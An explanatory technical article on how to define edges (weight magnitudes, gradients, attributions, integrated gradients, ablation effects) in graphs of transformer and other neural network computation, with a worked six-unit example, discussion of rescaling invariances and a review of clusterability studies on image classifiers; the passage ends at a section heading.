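# Weight-magnitude and interaction-based edges in graphs of transformer computation

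## Neural networks as graphs and the ways to define an edge

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on. The weights are the network's parameters, which training adjusts, and a neuron's activation is the number it produces on a given input. The network can be represented as a graph whose nodes, or units, are neurons or larger or more abstract parts. Each edge has a number that measures how strongly it connects two units.

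Researchers mostly draw these graphs to divide them into clusters. If edges are strong within clusters and weak between them, each cluster may carry out one capability, such as writing code, and an engineer could study, edit or remove that capability without changing the rest. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) give a related reason to look for clusters, which is that people can inspect them one by one and combine what they learn to understand the whole system.

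Whether clustering works depends on the edges, because they are the algorithm's only input. A weight-magnitude edge is the absolute value of the weight joining two units, which can be read from the parameters without running the network. An interaction-based edge is a measure of one unit's influence on another over a set of inputs.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a communication channel. The stream begins as an embedding of the token. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection, performs a computation, and adds the result back. An unembedding matrix then converts the final stream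 into logits, one score for each possible next token.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the output of a head at position $i$ is a weighted sum over the positions up to $i$. With column vectors,

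$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The product $W_O W_V$ is the head's output-value part, and it determines what the head copies and how it writes the copy. The attention shares come from the query-key part, $W_Q^\top W_K$, which scores how well each pair of positions matches. If one holds the shares fixed, everything left in the head is linear. Several of the edge definitions below exploit this.

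The other kind of layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token at a time. An input matrix reads from the stream into a layer of neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and an output matrix writes the result back.

### Virtual weights

In a plain stack of MLP layers, every neuron has a weight to every neuron in the next layer, and that weight can serve as the edge. Two units in distant layers of a transformer have no such weight between them; the earlier unit writes to the residual stream and the later one reads from it. Since layers only add to the stream, what an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless one in between cancels it. The graph therefore has edges that skip layers, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) joins two components whenever the output of one can contribute to the other.

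The strength of such a connection is a virtual weight, the product of what one unit writes and what the other reads. For whole layers it is the matrix $W_I^{t} W_O^{s}$, where $W_O^{s}$ is the output matrix of the earlier layer and $W_I^{t}$ is the input matrix of the later one. For two single units it is the dot product of the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. An attention head reads through three matrices, so Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, give it three virtual weights from each earlier component: $W_Q W_O^{s}$, $W_K W_O^{s}$ and $W_V W_O^{s}$. To reduce a matrix to a single edge, researchers usually take its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Elhage and colleagues also divide by the norms of the two matrices in the product, so that a head does not score high just for having large weights.

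However, most transformers normalize the stream before each read, which multiplies the virtual weight by a factor that changes with the input, as Tan and colleagues point out. Neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the neurons so far outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1. As a result, some virtual weights are interference weights, which *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* defines as connections through the stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

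*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 post, set aside weight graphs for transformers because the size of an attention block depends on the number of input tokens. Treating each attention head as a single node avoids this problem, but the graph then doesn't show how information moves between tokens.

### Six definitions of an edge

Take a source unit $s$ and a target unit $t$, with activations $a_s(x)$ and $a_t(x)$ on an input $x$. The plainest edge is the absolute weight,

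$$E_{ts} = \lvert W_{ts} \rvert .$$

Its counterpart for units that communicate through the residual stream is the absolute virtual weight,

$$E_{ts} = \lvert r_t^\top o_s \rvert ,$$

where $o_s$ is the direction $s$ writes and $r_t$ the direction $t$ reads. Neither needs any data. Both describe capacity: how far $s$ could move $t$ if $s$ were active. A source that is never active keeps its large edges, and rescaling the parameters can change an absolute weight while the network's outputs stay the same.

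The gradient, an entry of the Jacobian matrix, brings in the data:

$$J_{ts}(x) = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\bigg|_{x} .$$

It measures how much $t$ would change under a tiny nudge to $s$ on this particular input. If the nonlinearity has switched $t$ off, the gradient is zero however large the weight. But the gradient can be large when $s$ itself is silent, since it concerns a hypothetical nudge. Multiplying by the activation fixes that and gives the simplest attribution, an estimate of what $s$ actually contributed:

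$$A_{ts}(x) = a_s(x)\, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\bigg|_{x} .$$

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build graphs for single prompts from edges of this type. They differentiate the target's preactivation (its weighted sum before the nonlinearity) while holding attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt. Everything between source and target is then linear, and the edges entering a unit add up exactly to its preactivation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph omits any influence a unit has by changing where the heads attend. Tan and colleagues derive another advantage of attributions over raw weights. The product of activation and gradient stays the same if one rewrites each component's activations in different coordinates and adjusts the weights to match.

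A gradient taken at one point can still mislead. Suppose $t$ equals $s$ up to a ceiling of 1, and $s$ has the value 3. Nudging $s$ does nothing, so both the gradient and the attribution are zero, yet without $s$ the target would fall from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual activation. With zero as the baseline, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, use

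$$A^{\mathrm{IG}}_{ts}(x) = a_s(x) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial z_s}\bigg|_{z=\alpha a(x)} d\alpha ,$$

where $F_t$ computes the target from the activations $a(x)$ of the source's whole layer. In the ceiling example the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the attribution is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, which is right. For the common ReLU nonlinearity, which passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, the gradient does not change along the path once the biases have been folded into the weights. Integrated gradients then reduce to activation times gradient, and Bushnaq and colleagues skip the integral.

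The most direct definition removes the edge and looks at what happens to the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the network's prediction error:

$$\Delta_{ts}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x \text{ without } s \to t) - \mathcal{L}(x) .$$

To ablate the edge from $s$ to $t$ without affecting the other edges from $s$, Bushnaq and colleagues run the layer once with $s$ set to zero and keep only the result for $t$. They then run the layer with $s$ unchanged, keep the results for all the other targets, and pass the combined activations through the rest of the network. They acknowledge that setting a unit to zero can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. Tan and colleagues instead replace the message along the edge with the one the network produces on an altered prompt.

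Ablation is the most direct measure, but the main reason to use others is that it takes so much computation. Each edge needs its own forward computation, and a graph of single neurons can have more than a billion edges even in a fairly small language model. The effects of single ablations also do not always add up. Tan and colleagues prove that when two edges enter the same component, the leading part of their joint effect can include a term that depends on both changes together.

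### Signs and averages

Raw weights, gradients and attributions all have signs, positive where the source pushes the target up and negative where it pushes it down. Ablation effects also have signs, and a rise in loss when an edge is removed means the edge was reducing the loss. The clustering methods described below need a single non-negative number per edge, so researchers have to discard the signs at some point. For edges that depend on data, it matters whether they do this before or after averaging over inputs.

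Suppose an edge contributes +2 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half. Its mean contribution is 0, so a graph built from means would omit it. Its mean absolute value and its root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) are both 2. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the root mean square because positive and negative attributions can cancel in a plain sum.

Mean absolute value and root mean square can also rank edges differently. If one edge contributes 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, and another contributes 0.5 on every input, the first has a lower mean absolute value (0.1 versus 0.5) but a higher root mean square (1 versus 0.5). Root mean square is therefore probably better for finding a capability that few inputs in the data require.

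A weight graph and an activity graph of the same network can be nearly uncorrelated. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) computed both for attention heads. Its weight edge is the sum of the Frobenius norms of the three virtual weights between two heads. Its activity edge is the correlation between the sizes of the two heads' outputs over a varied text corpus, after removing the part that follows the overall size of the residual stream. Across all forward pairs of heads, the correlation between the two sets of edges was 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M. The correlation was higher within some parts of a network, reaching 0.40 in the earliest third of Pythia's layers.

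The two graphs are therefore nearly unrelated overall. This does not establish which one reflects the computation, because correlated activity does not imply influence. As Li and colleagues caution, the activity of two heads that respond to the same upstream signal will rise and fall together even if neither head affects the other.

### From edges to clusters

Graph clustering looks for groups of units with heavy edges inside and light edges between. The usual score is the normalized cut, or n-cut. Let $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ be the total weight of the edges leaving cluster $X_i$, and let $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ be the total edge weight attached to its units, with edges inside the cluster counted once from each end. For $k$ clusters, Filan and colleagues use

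$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)} .$$

A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated, and the sum cannot exceed $k$. For example, if four units in a row are joined by edges of weight 4, 1 and 4, cutting the middle edge gives two clusters, each with a volume of 9 and an outgoing weight of 1, so the n-cut is about 0.22. Grouping the first unit with the third and the second with the fourth gives 2, the maximum for two clusters. In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) includes an extra factor of one half in the formula, which doesn't affect how clusterings rank. She also interprets each term as the chance that a walker who moves around the graph, picking edges in proportion to their weight, leaves the cluster at the next step.

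Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact search on large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Form the normalized Laplacian $I - D^{-1}A$, where $A$ is the symmetric matrix of edge weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding each unit's total edge weight.
2. Compute the eigenvectors that belong to the $k$ smallest eigenvalues, and use each unit's $k$ entries in them as its coordinates.
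3. Group the resulting points with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres.

It is easiest to see why the method works in a graph made of $k$ disconnected pieces. All the units in one piece get identical coordinates, so grouping them is trivial. Weak edges between the pieces spread out each piece's points slightly. However, the method isn't guaranteed to find a cut close to the best one. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs that can be split by cutting 2 edges, but where an unnormalized version of the method cuts a number of edges that grows with the ladder's length.

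The main alternative to n-cut is a modularity score, which compares the edge weight inside clusters with the weight expected if edges were placed at random but each unit kept its total edge weight.

Neither score measures what the network does. Spectral clustering returns $k$ clusters from any graph, even that of an untrained network, so Filan and colleagues compare each trained network's n-cut with the n-cuts of copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer. This comparison can show that a network is more clusterable than the distribution of its weights would explain, but not whether the clusters have a function.

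### When a cluster tracks a capability

A capability here means performance on an identifiable task or kind of input. A cluster that tracks a capability should be necessary for it, so ablating the cluster should reduce performance on that task while mostly preserving performance on others. If ablation severely reduces performance on every task, the cluster may just contain components that all tasks use.

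The cluster should also be sufficient, meaning that the model can still perform the task when everything else is removed. Tan and colleagues include sufficiency in their definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that can reproduce a given behaviour by itself. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* proposed testing sufficiency in OPT, a family of language models from Meta, by removing everything except the parts responsible for writing code, giving the model a passage of Shakespeare, and seeing whether it continues in code. The post also notes that someone could cheat by altering the unembedding so that the model outputs only code, even though the parts that process Shakespeare are still running.

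Both tests need a comparison with random clusters of the same size, preferably with the same number of units from each layer. Removing any twelfth of a network's units will usually do some damage, and keeping only a large enough random subset may preserve much of the network's performance. Only the difference from random clusters is therefore evidence for the edge definition that produced the partition.

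Results from Li and colleagues illustrate how much of a high score a baseline can account for, although they checked clusters against known labels and did no ablations. Earlier research had assigned seven roles to 26 heads of GPT-2 Small that together work out which name should complete a sentence. Li and colleagues clustered all 144 heads by correlated activity and found that 81 to 85 percent of the labelled heads sat in the main cluster for their role, depending on how the correlations were computed. A copy of the network with random weights scored 70 percent, and shuffling the role labels gave about 66 percent. On normalized mutual information, which also measures how well the clusters separate different roles, the trained network scored 0.37 to 0.41 and the random one 0.05.

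## A six-unit network in which the definitions disagree

The definitions above can divide the same network into different clusters, as an example with six units shows. The network is untrained, and its weights were chosen to make the definitions disagree. The example can show what may go wrong with each kind of edge, but not how often this happens in real models.

The network has four source units, $s_1$, $s_2$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and two ReLU targets, $t_1$ and $t_2$. Two types of input occur equally often. On type 1, $s_1$ and $c_1$ equal 1 and the other two sources equal 0. On type 2, $s_2$ and $c_2$ equal 1 and the other two equal 0. The targets compute

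$$t_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 + 3s_2 - 5c_2), \qquad t_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_2 + 3s_1 - 5c_1).$$

On type 1, $t_1$ has preactivation 1 and outputs 1, while $t_2$ has preactivation $3 - 5 = -2$ and outputs 0. On type 2 the roles are reversed, so $t_1$ detects type 1 and $t_2$ detects type 2. Each $s$ unit excites the wrong target three times as strongly as the right one, but the $c$ unit active at the same time inhibits the wrong target enough to keep its output at 0.

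### The clusters each definition gives

With absolute weights as edges, the best split into two clusters is $\{s_1, c_1, t_2\}$ and $\{s_2, c_2, t_1\}$. It cuts only the two edges of weight 1, and each cluster has a volume of 18, so the n-cut is $2/18 + 2/18 \approx 0.22$. The split into $\{s_1, c_1, t_1\}$ and $\{s_2, c_2, t_2\}$, which groups each target with the sources that are active when it fires, cuts edges with a total weight of 16 and has an n-cut of 1.78, close to the maximum of 2.

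The low score does not reflect what the network computes on these inputs. If we replace the weights 3 and −5 with $p$ and $-q$, both targets give the same outputs as before on both types, as long as $q$ is at least $p$. The n-cut of the weight clusters is then $2/(1+p+q)$. With $p = 300$ and $q = 500$ it falls to 0.0025, and the clusters look almost perfectly separated.

The other definitions give the following edges, each a root mean square over the two input types. Each column covers two edges that are equal by symmetry.

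| Edge definition | $s_1$–$t_1$, $s_2$–$t_2$ | $s_1$–$t_2$, $s_2$–$t_1$ | $c_1$–$t_2$, $c_2$–$t_1$ | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | 1 | 3 | 5 | $\{s_1,c_1,t_2\}$, $\{s_2,c_2,t_1\}$ |
| Gradient of the target's output | 0.71 | 2.12 | 3.54 | $\{s_1,c_1,t_2\}$, $\{s_2,c_2,t_1\}$ |
| Attribution to the target's preactivation | 0.71 | 2.12 | 3.54 | $\{s_1,c_1,t_2\}$, $\{s_2,c_2,t_1\}$ |
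| Integrated gradients to the target's output | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | $\{s_1,t_1\}$, $\{s_2,t_2\}$ |
| Change in the target's output when the edge is set to zero | 0.71 | 0 | 2.12 | $\{s_1,c_2,t_1\}$, $\{s_2,c_1,t_2\}$ |

Integrated gradients leave only the two edges that make a target fire. On type 1, the preactivation of $t_2$ is negative all along the path from the zero baseline, so the gradient of $t_2$ is zero and neither $s_1$ nor $c_1$ gets attribution for it. The units $c_1$ and $c_2$ have no edges.

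Ablation recovers the inhibitory edges. On type 1, removing the edge from $c_1$ to $t_2$ raises the output of $t_2$ from 0 to 3, while removing the edge from $s_1$ to $t_2$ has no effect because $t_2$ was already silent. Each target therefore falls in the same cluster as the source that correctly excites it and the source that keeps it silent.

Attributions to the preactivation give the same clusters as the weights. On type 1, $s_1$ contributes 3 to the preactivation of $t_2$ and $c_1$ contributes −5, even though the ReLU then outputs zero. Every source is active on half of the inputs, so every edge is its absolute weight divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling all the edges of a graph by the same factor leaves the n-cut unchanged, as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) points out.

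The plain gradient gives the same numbers for a different reason. When $t_1$ fires on type 1, its gradient with respect to $s_2$ is 3, even though $s_2$ is 0.

So an edge definition can depend on data and still reproduce the weight graph exactly, as two of the four data-dependent definitions in the table do. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also use preactivations, but they include only active units, so $t_2$ would not appear in a graph for a type 1 input. Weighting each connection by how often its two units are active together would likewise leave only $s_1$–$t_1$ and $s_2$–$t_2$.

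### Which clusters carry a capability

The tests of necessity and sufficiency apply directly to the network's two capabilities, detecting type 1 and detecting type 2. Removing the weight cluster $\{s_1, c_1, t_2\}$ leaves $t_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3s_2 - 5c_2)$, which is 0 on both types, so both capabilities are lost. Removing the other weight cluster has the same result, and neither cluster can detect either type on its own.

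Removing the ablation cluster $\{s_1, c_2, t_1\}$ instead leaves $t_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_2 - 5c_1)$, which still outputs 1 on type 2 and 0 on type 1, so the network has lost one capability and kept the other. The clusters from integrated gradients also pass this test, as does the split into $\{s_1, c_1, t_1\}$ and $\{s_2, c_2, t_2\}$. All three splits group $s_1$ with $t_1$ and $s_2$ with $t_2$, and differ only in where they put the $c$ units.

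That difference matters for edits smaller than a whole cluster. Someone who looked at the integrated-gradients graph might delete $c_1$ and $c_2$ because they look idle. Each target would then output 3 on the wrong type and 1 on the right type. But if $s_2$ is removed, $t_1$ no longer needs $c_2$. Whether $c_2$ belongs to the type 1 detector therefore depends on whether the rest of the network is kept.

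### Coactivation and inhibition

A large excitatory weight has no effect on the target if the target never fires while the source is active, which is the case for $s_1$ and $t_2$. Requiring coactivation removes such edges. But successful inhibition also leaves its target silent, so the same requirement removes the inhibitory edge from $c_1$ to $t_2$, even though the network needs it.

Dropping the negative weights does not repair the weight graph. With only the positive weights, the partition into $\{s_1, t_2\}$ and $\{s_2, t_1\}$ has a lower n-cut (0.5) than the partition into $\{s_1, t_1\}$ and $\{s_2, t_2\}$ (1.5).

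Correlations between activations have a different problem with signs. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) built one set of graphs from squared Spearman correlations between neurons' preactivations (a Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of raw values). They note that neither these edges nor absolute weights distinguish positive from negative associations. In the six-unit network, any two units are either perfectly correlated or perfectly anticorrelated, so every squared correlation is 1 and the graph has no clusters. Keeping only the positive correlations gives the clusters $\{s_1, c_1, t_1\}$ and $\{s_2, c_2, t_2\}$.

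A weakness of ablation is that its result depends on what replaces the removed message. We can replace each message with the one the network sends on the other input type, much as Tan and colleagues do with altered prompts. On type 2, $t_2$ then receives an extra 3 from $s_1$ without the −5 that always accompanies it in the data, and its output rises from 1 to 4. The edges become 0.71, 2.12 and 2.24 in the order of the table, and the best split is again $\{s_1, c_1, t_2\}$ and $\{s_2, c_2, t_1\}$, with an n-cut of 0.28. The large weights have an effect here because swapping single messages creates combinations that never occur in the data.

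This example is also the best argument for weight-magnitude edges. If an input activated $s_1$ but not $c_1$, $t_2$ would output 3. The weight graph includes that possibility, which a graph based only on the two existing input types leaves out. This could make the weight graph more useful for questions about unusual inputs.

Another difficulty affects both kinds of edge. Since $s_1$ and $c_1$ are equal on every input in the data, only the sum of their weights to a target matters. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of three ways different parameters can implement the same function on a dataset. If the activations in a layer are linearly dependent, one can move weight between them without changing that function.

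We can set the weight from $s_1$ to $t_1$ to 21 and add a weight of −20 from $c_1$ to $t_1$, then do the same for $s_2$, $c_2$ and $t_2$. Every activation stays the same on both types of input. But the best split of the weight graph is now $\{s_1, c_1, t_1\}$ and $\{s_2, c_2, t_2\}$, with an n-cut of 0.33, compared with 1.67 for its former clusters. The integrated gradients also change, to 21 for $s_1$ and −20 for $c_1$. Treating $s_1$ and $c_1$ as a single direction fixes this, since they can't be distinguished using the data. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues propose a change of basis that removes such dependent directions.

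### Changing the scale of one unit

A ReLU unit's weights can also be rescaled without changing the network's output on any possible input. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then leaves the next layer's input unchanged.

If each target in the original network feeds an output with weight 1, rescaling $t_1$ in this way changes its incoming weights to 10, 30 and −50 and its outgoing weight to 0.1. Among the six units, the best weight clusters are now $\{c_1, t_2\}$ and $\{s_1, s_2, c_2, t_1\}$, with an n-cut of 0.31, while the previous best split now scores 0.47. $s_1$ has changed clusters, although the network still computes the same function.

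More generally, let $k_s$ and $k_t$ be the factors by which one rescales the activations of a source and a target. The edges change as follows:

$$W_{ts} \to \frac{k_t}{k_s} W_{ts}, \qquad A_{ts} \to k_t A_{ts}, \qquad \Delta_{ts} \to \Delta_{ts}.$$

The weight depends on the scales of both the source and the target, while the attribution $A_{ts}$ depends only on the target's scale. In the example, the attribution from $s_1$ to $t_1$ grows from 1 to 10, while the attribution from $t_1$ to its output stays at 1. Attributions to preactivations grow in the same way, so clusters based on them change exactly as the weight-based clusters do.

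Interaction-based edges therefore need normalization too. We can divide each attribution by the root mean square activation of the target, or multiply it by the gradient of the loss with respect to the target, which shrinks by the same factor $k_t$. Bushnaq and colleagues remove this freedom of scale in *The Local Interaction Basis* by whitening and rescaling the activations beforehand. The ablation effect $\Delta_{ts}$ needs no correction because it is a change in the loss, which does not depend on the units in which hidden activations are measured.

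Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how much this matters when researchers choose which ReLU units to keep in a smaller network. One score was the variance of a unit's activation. The other multiplied that variance by the squared norm of the unit's outgoing weights to estimate the unit's effect on the logits. Asiaee rescaled units by factors between 0.01 and 100, without changing the network's function, and compared the sets of units that each score selected before and after. The overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) was 0.35 for the variance score, about what random selection would give, and 1.0 for the logit score. These scores are for units rather than edges, but the variance score fails for the same reason.

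### The same freedom in transformers

Attention heads have this freedom regardless of the nonlinearity in the MLPs. A head's output depends on its value and output matrices only through the product $W_O W_V$, so replacing $W_V$ by $G W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O G^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix $G$. For example, multiplying $W_V$ by 10 and dividing $W_O$ by 10 makes the head's incoming value connections, $W_V W_O^{s}$, ten times as strong and all its outgoing virtual weights ten times as weak. Using the complete product $W_O W_V$ for both heads would avoid this. Dividing by the norms of the matrices, as Elhage and colleagues do, also cancels a simple scaling factor.

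Queries and keys can be rescaled against each other in the same way, because attention scores depend only on $W_Q^\top W_K$. Multiplying $W_Q$ by 10 and dividing $W_K$ by 10 makes an earlier head appear to influence a later one mostly through the later head's queries. It also changes the sum of the norms of the three virtual weights, which Li and colleagues used as their weight edge.

Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), this reduces the permitted changes from any invertible matrix to one rotation and one scaling for each pair of dimensions. A head with $D$ dimensions then has $D$ free numbers instead of $D^2$. Scaling the whole query matrix is still allowed.

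For MLPs, the answer depends on the nonlinearity. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the input and output matrices of a ReLU layer as an exact pair, but not those of a GELU layer. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplying its input by 10 does not multiply its output by 10. Many newer models use a gated layer called SwiGLU,

$$W_{\text{down}}\big[\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big],$$

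where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The branch through $W_{\text{up}}$ is linear, so each neuron's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ can trade scale with its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The gate matrix cannot take part, since Swish is not proportional either. As *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes, a SwiGLU layer therefore has as many free scaling factors as a ReLU layer with the same number of neurons, but in a different pair of matrices.

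The residual stream has a freedom of another kind, which is harmless for virtual weights. *ARO* (2026) describes how one can rotate the entire stream without changing the model's output, provided that the embedding, every layer and the unembedding all use the same rotation $R$. A unit that wrote direction $o_s$ now writes $R o_s$, and a unit that read direction $r_t$ now reads $R r_t$, so

$$(R r_t)^\top (R o_s) = r_t^\top R^\top R\, o_s = r_t^\top o_s .$$

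Individual weights between a neuron and a coordinate of the residual stream do change, which is a good reason not to use those coordinates as units in a weight graph.

The rotation is compatible with RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, because RMSNorm divides the stream by its length (up to a constant) and a rotation preserves length. This requires first absorbing RMSNorm's learned scale factors into the neighbouring weights, as *QuaRot* (2024) notes. The rotation also works in models with the older LayerNorm after moving the subtraction of the mean into the adjacent linear layers, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes.

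In *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), Kim examined eight public models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the norms of their paired matrices. These imbalances are much milder than the factor of 10 above. However, engineers also rescale weights on purpose, for example when they compress a model to lower numerical precision, and a weight graph drawn afterwards would reflect that rescaling.

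Kim also shows that rescaling can have serious consequences when scores depend on scale. The experiments ranked attention heads by the size of their parameters' gradients, which shrink when the weights are scaled up and grow when they are scaled down. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling typically had only one in common. In the most extreme pruning test, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning, but their rankings disagreed on 4 of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version was 50.92 percent accurate and the other 94.84 percent.

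The scale of a weight still has some meaning, because it affects how the network learns afterward. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim rescaled matrix pairs in a 123.8-million-parameter model partway through training. The validation loss barely changed at first, but the final perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 3.78 higher than without the rescaling. A weight graph may therefore contain information about future training even where it misrepresents the network's present computation.

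### Whether weight-clustering studies correct for scale

Filan and colleagues describe the ReLU rescaling when discussing a method for training networks to be more clusterable. They warn that a network could use it to lower its n-cut without becoming more modular "in any real sense". To prevent this, they rescale after every training step so that each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias have a norm of $\sqrt{2}$, and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. Doing this to the six-unit network would undo the rescaling of $t_1$ and restore the n-cut of 0.22.

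They use this correction only with that training method. When they cluster ordinary multilayer perceptrons, the edges are the raw absolute weights. Their comparison with shuffled networks doesn't solve the problem, because rescaling concentrates large weights on particular neurons and shuffling scatters them across the layer. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which their paper superseded, relies on the fact that n-cut doesn't change when all the weights are scaled together, but this does not cover rescaling a single unit.

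Batch normalization standardizes each unit's preactivation and then applies a learned scale and offset. For image networks that use it, Filan and colleagues and Hod and colleagues both divide the weights by the standard deviation and multiply them by the learned scale. This cancels any rescaling of the weights before the normalization. But multiplying the learned scale and offset by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 still changes the adjusted edges, although the network computes the same function.

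Training with a penalty on squared weights probably reduces this problem. Among all rescaled versions of a ReLU unit, the penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, so it pushes every unit towards that scaling. Filan and colleagues trained many of their networks without such a penalty. The correlation graphs of Hod and colleagues avoid the problem because multiplying a unit's preactivation by a positive number leaves its ranks unchanged.

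## Absolute weights as edges in image classifiers

The studies that established clustering by absolute weight used image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* introduced the approach in 2020, and Filan and colleagues extended it in 2021. Hod and colleagues then examined whether the clusters have a function. Filan's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, covers the two later studies.

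In a multilayer perceptron, every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the output logits. Every absolute weight is an edge, so edges join only neurons in adjacent layers. The graph leaves out the biases, as well as any neuron that has lost all its connections.

The layers of a convolutional network slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, a map of where a certain pattern appears. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as a node. A small grid of weights, often three by three, connects each pair of channels in adjacent layers, and the edge between them is the sum of the grid's absolute values. Using the square root of the sum of squares gave much the same results. The graph excludes the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

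### Trained networks and their shuffles

A network can have a low n-cut just because its weights are uneven. If most weights are near zero and a few are large, a clustering algorithm can usually find a split that cuts little weight. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with shuffled copies, 50 of them in most experiments. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

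The 2021 study mostly used 12 clusters. The 2020 version used 4 clusters and 320 shuffles, on perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After ordinary training came a phase of pruning, which removes small weights, until 90 percent of the weights were gone. The reason for pruning was that pressure to minimize connections may be what makes biological systems modular. Half of the networks also used dropout, a training method that silences random neurons at each step. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with ten networks for each combination:

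| Dataset | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

The trained networks had a lower mean n-cut than their shuffles in five of the six combinations. The exception was CIFAR-10 without dropout, where five of the ten networks were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles. In the other five combinations, the differences were small. Dividing an n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of it. For Fashion-MNIST with dropout, this share is 43 percent in the trained networks and 50 percent in their shuffles.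 In untrained networks it is about 60 percent. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The 2021 study covered more architectures, with mixed results. Perceptrons were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles as long as they were trained without a penalty on weight size. Pruning did not make small networks with three convolutional layers more clusterable than their shuffles, though a penalty on squared weights did so before pruning. Larger VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were more clusterable than their shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. Six public networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

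Filan describes the effects of weight penalties as irregular, since they sometimes produced remarkably unclusterable networks. This complicates using weight magnitudes as edges, because the scale of each ReLU unit is more arbitrary without a penalty on squared weights.

Results were similar with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, but with 2 clusters none of the 40 pruned perceptrons trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST beat its shuffles. This is probably because the best way to split such a network in two is to separate its early layers from its late ones. If all connections had the same average weight, cutting between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34, close to the perceptrons' actual n-cuts of 0.31 to 0.33. Shuffling within a weight matrix doesn't change the total weight between two layers, so it can't affect that cut.

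### What a low n-cut leaves open

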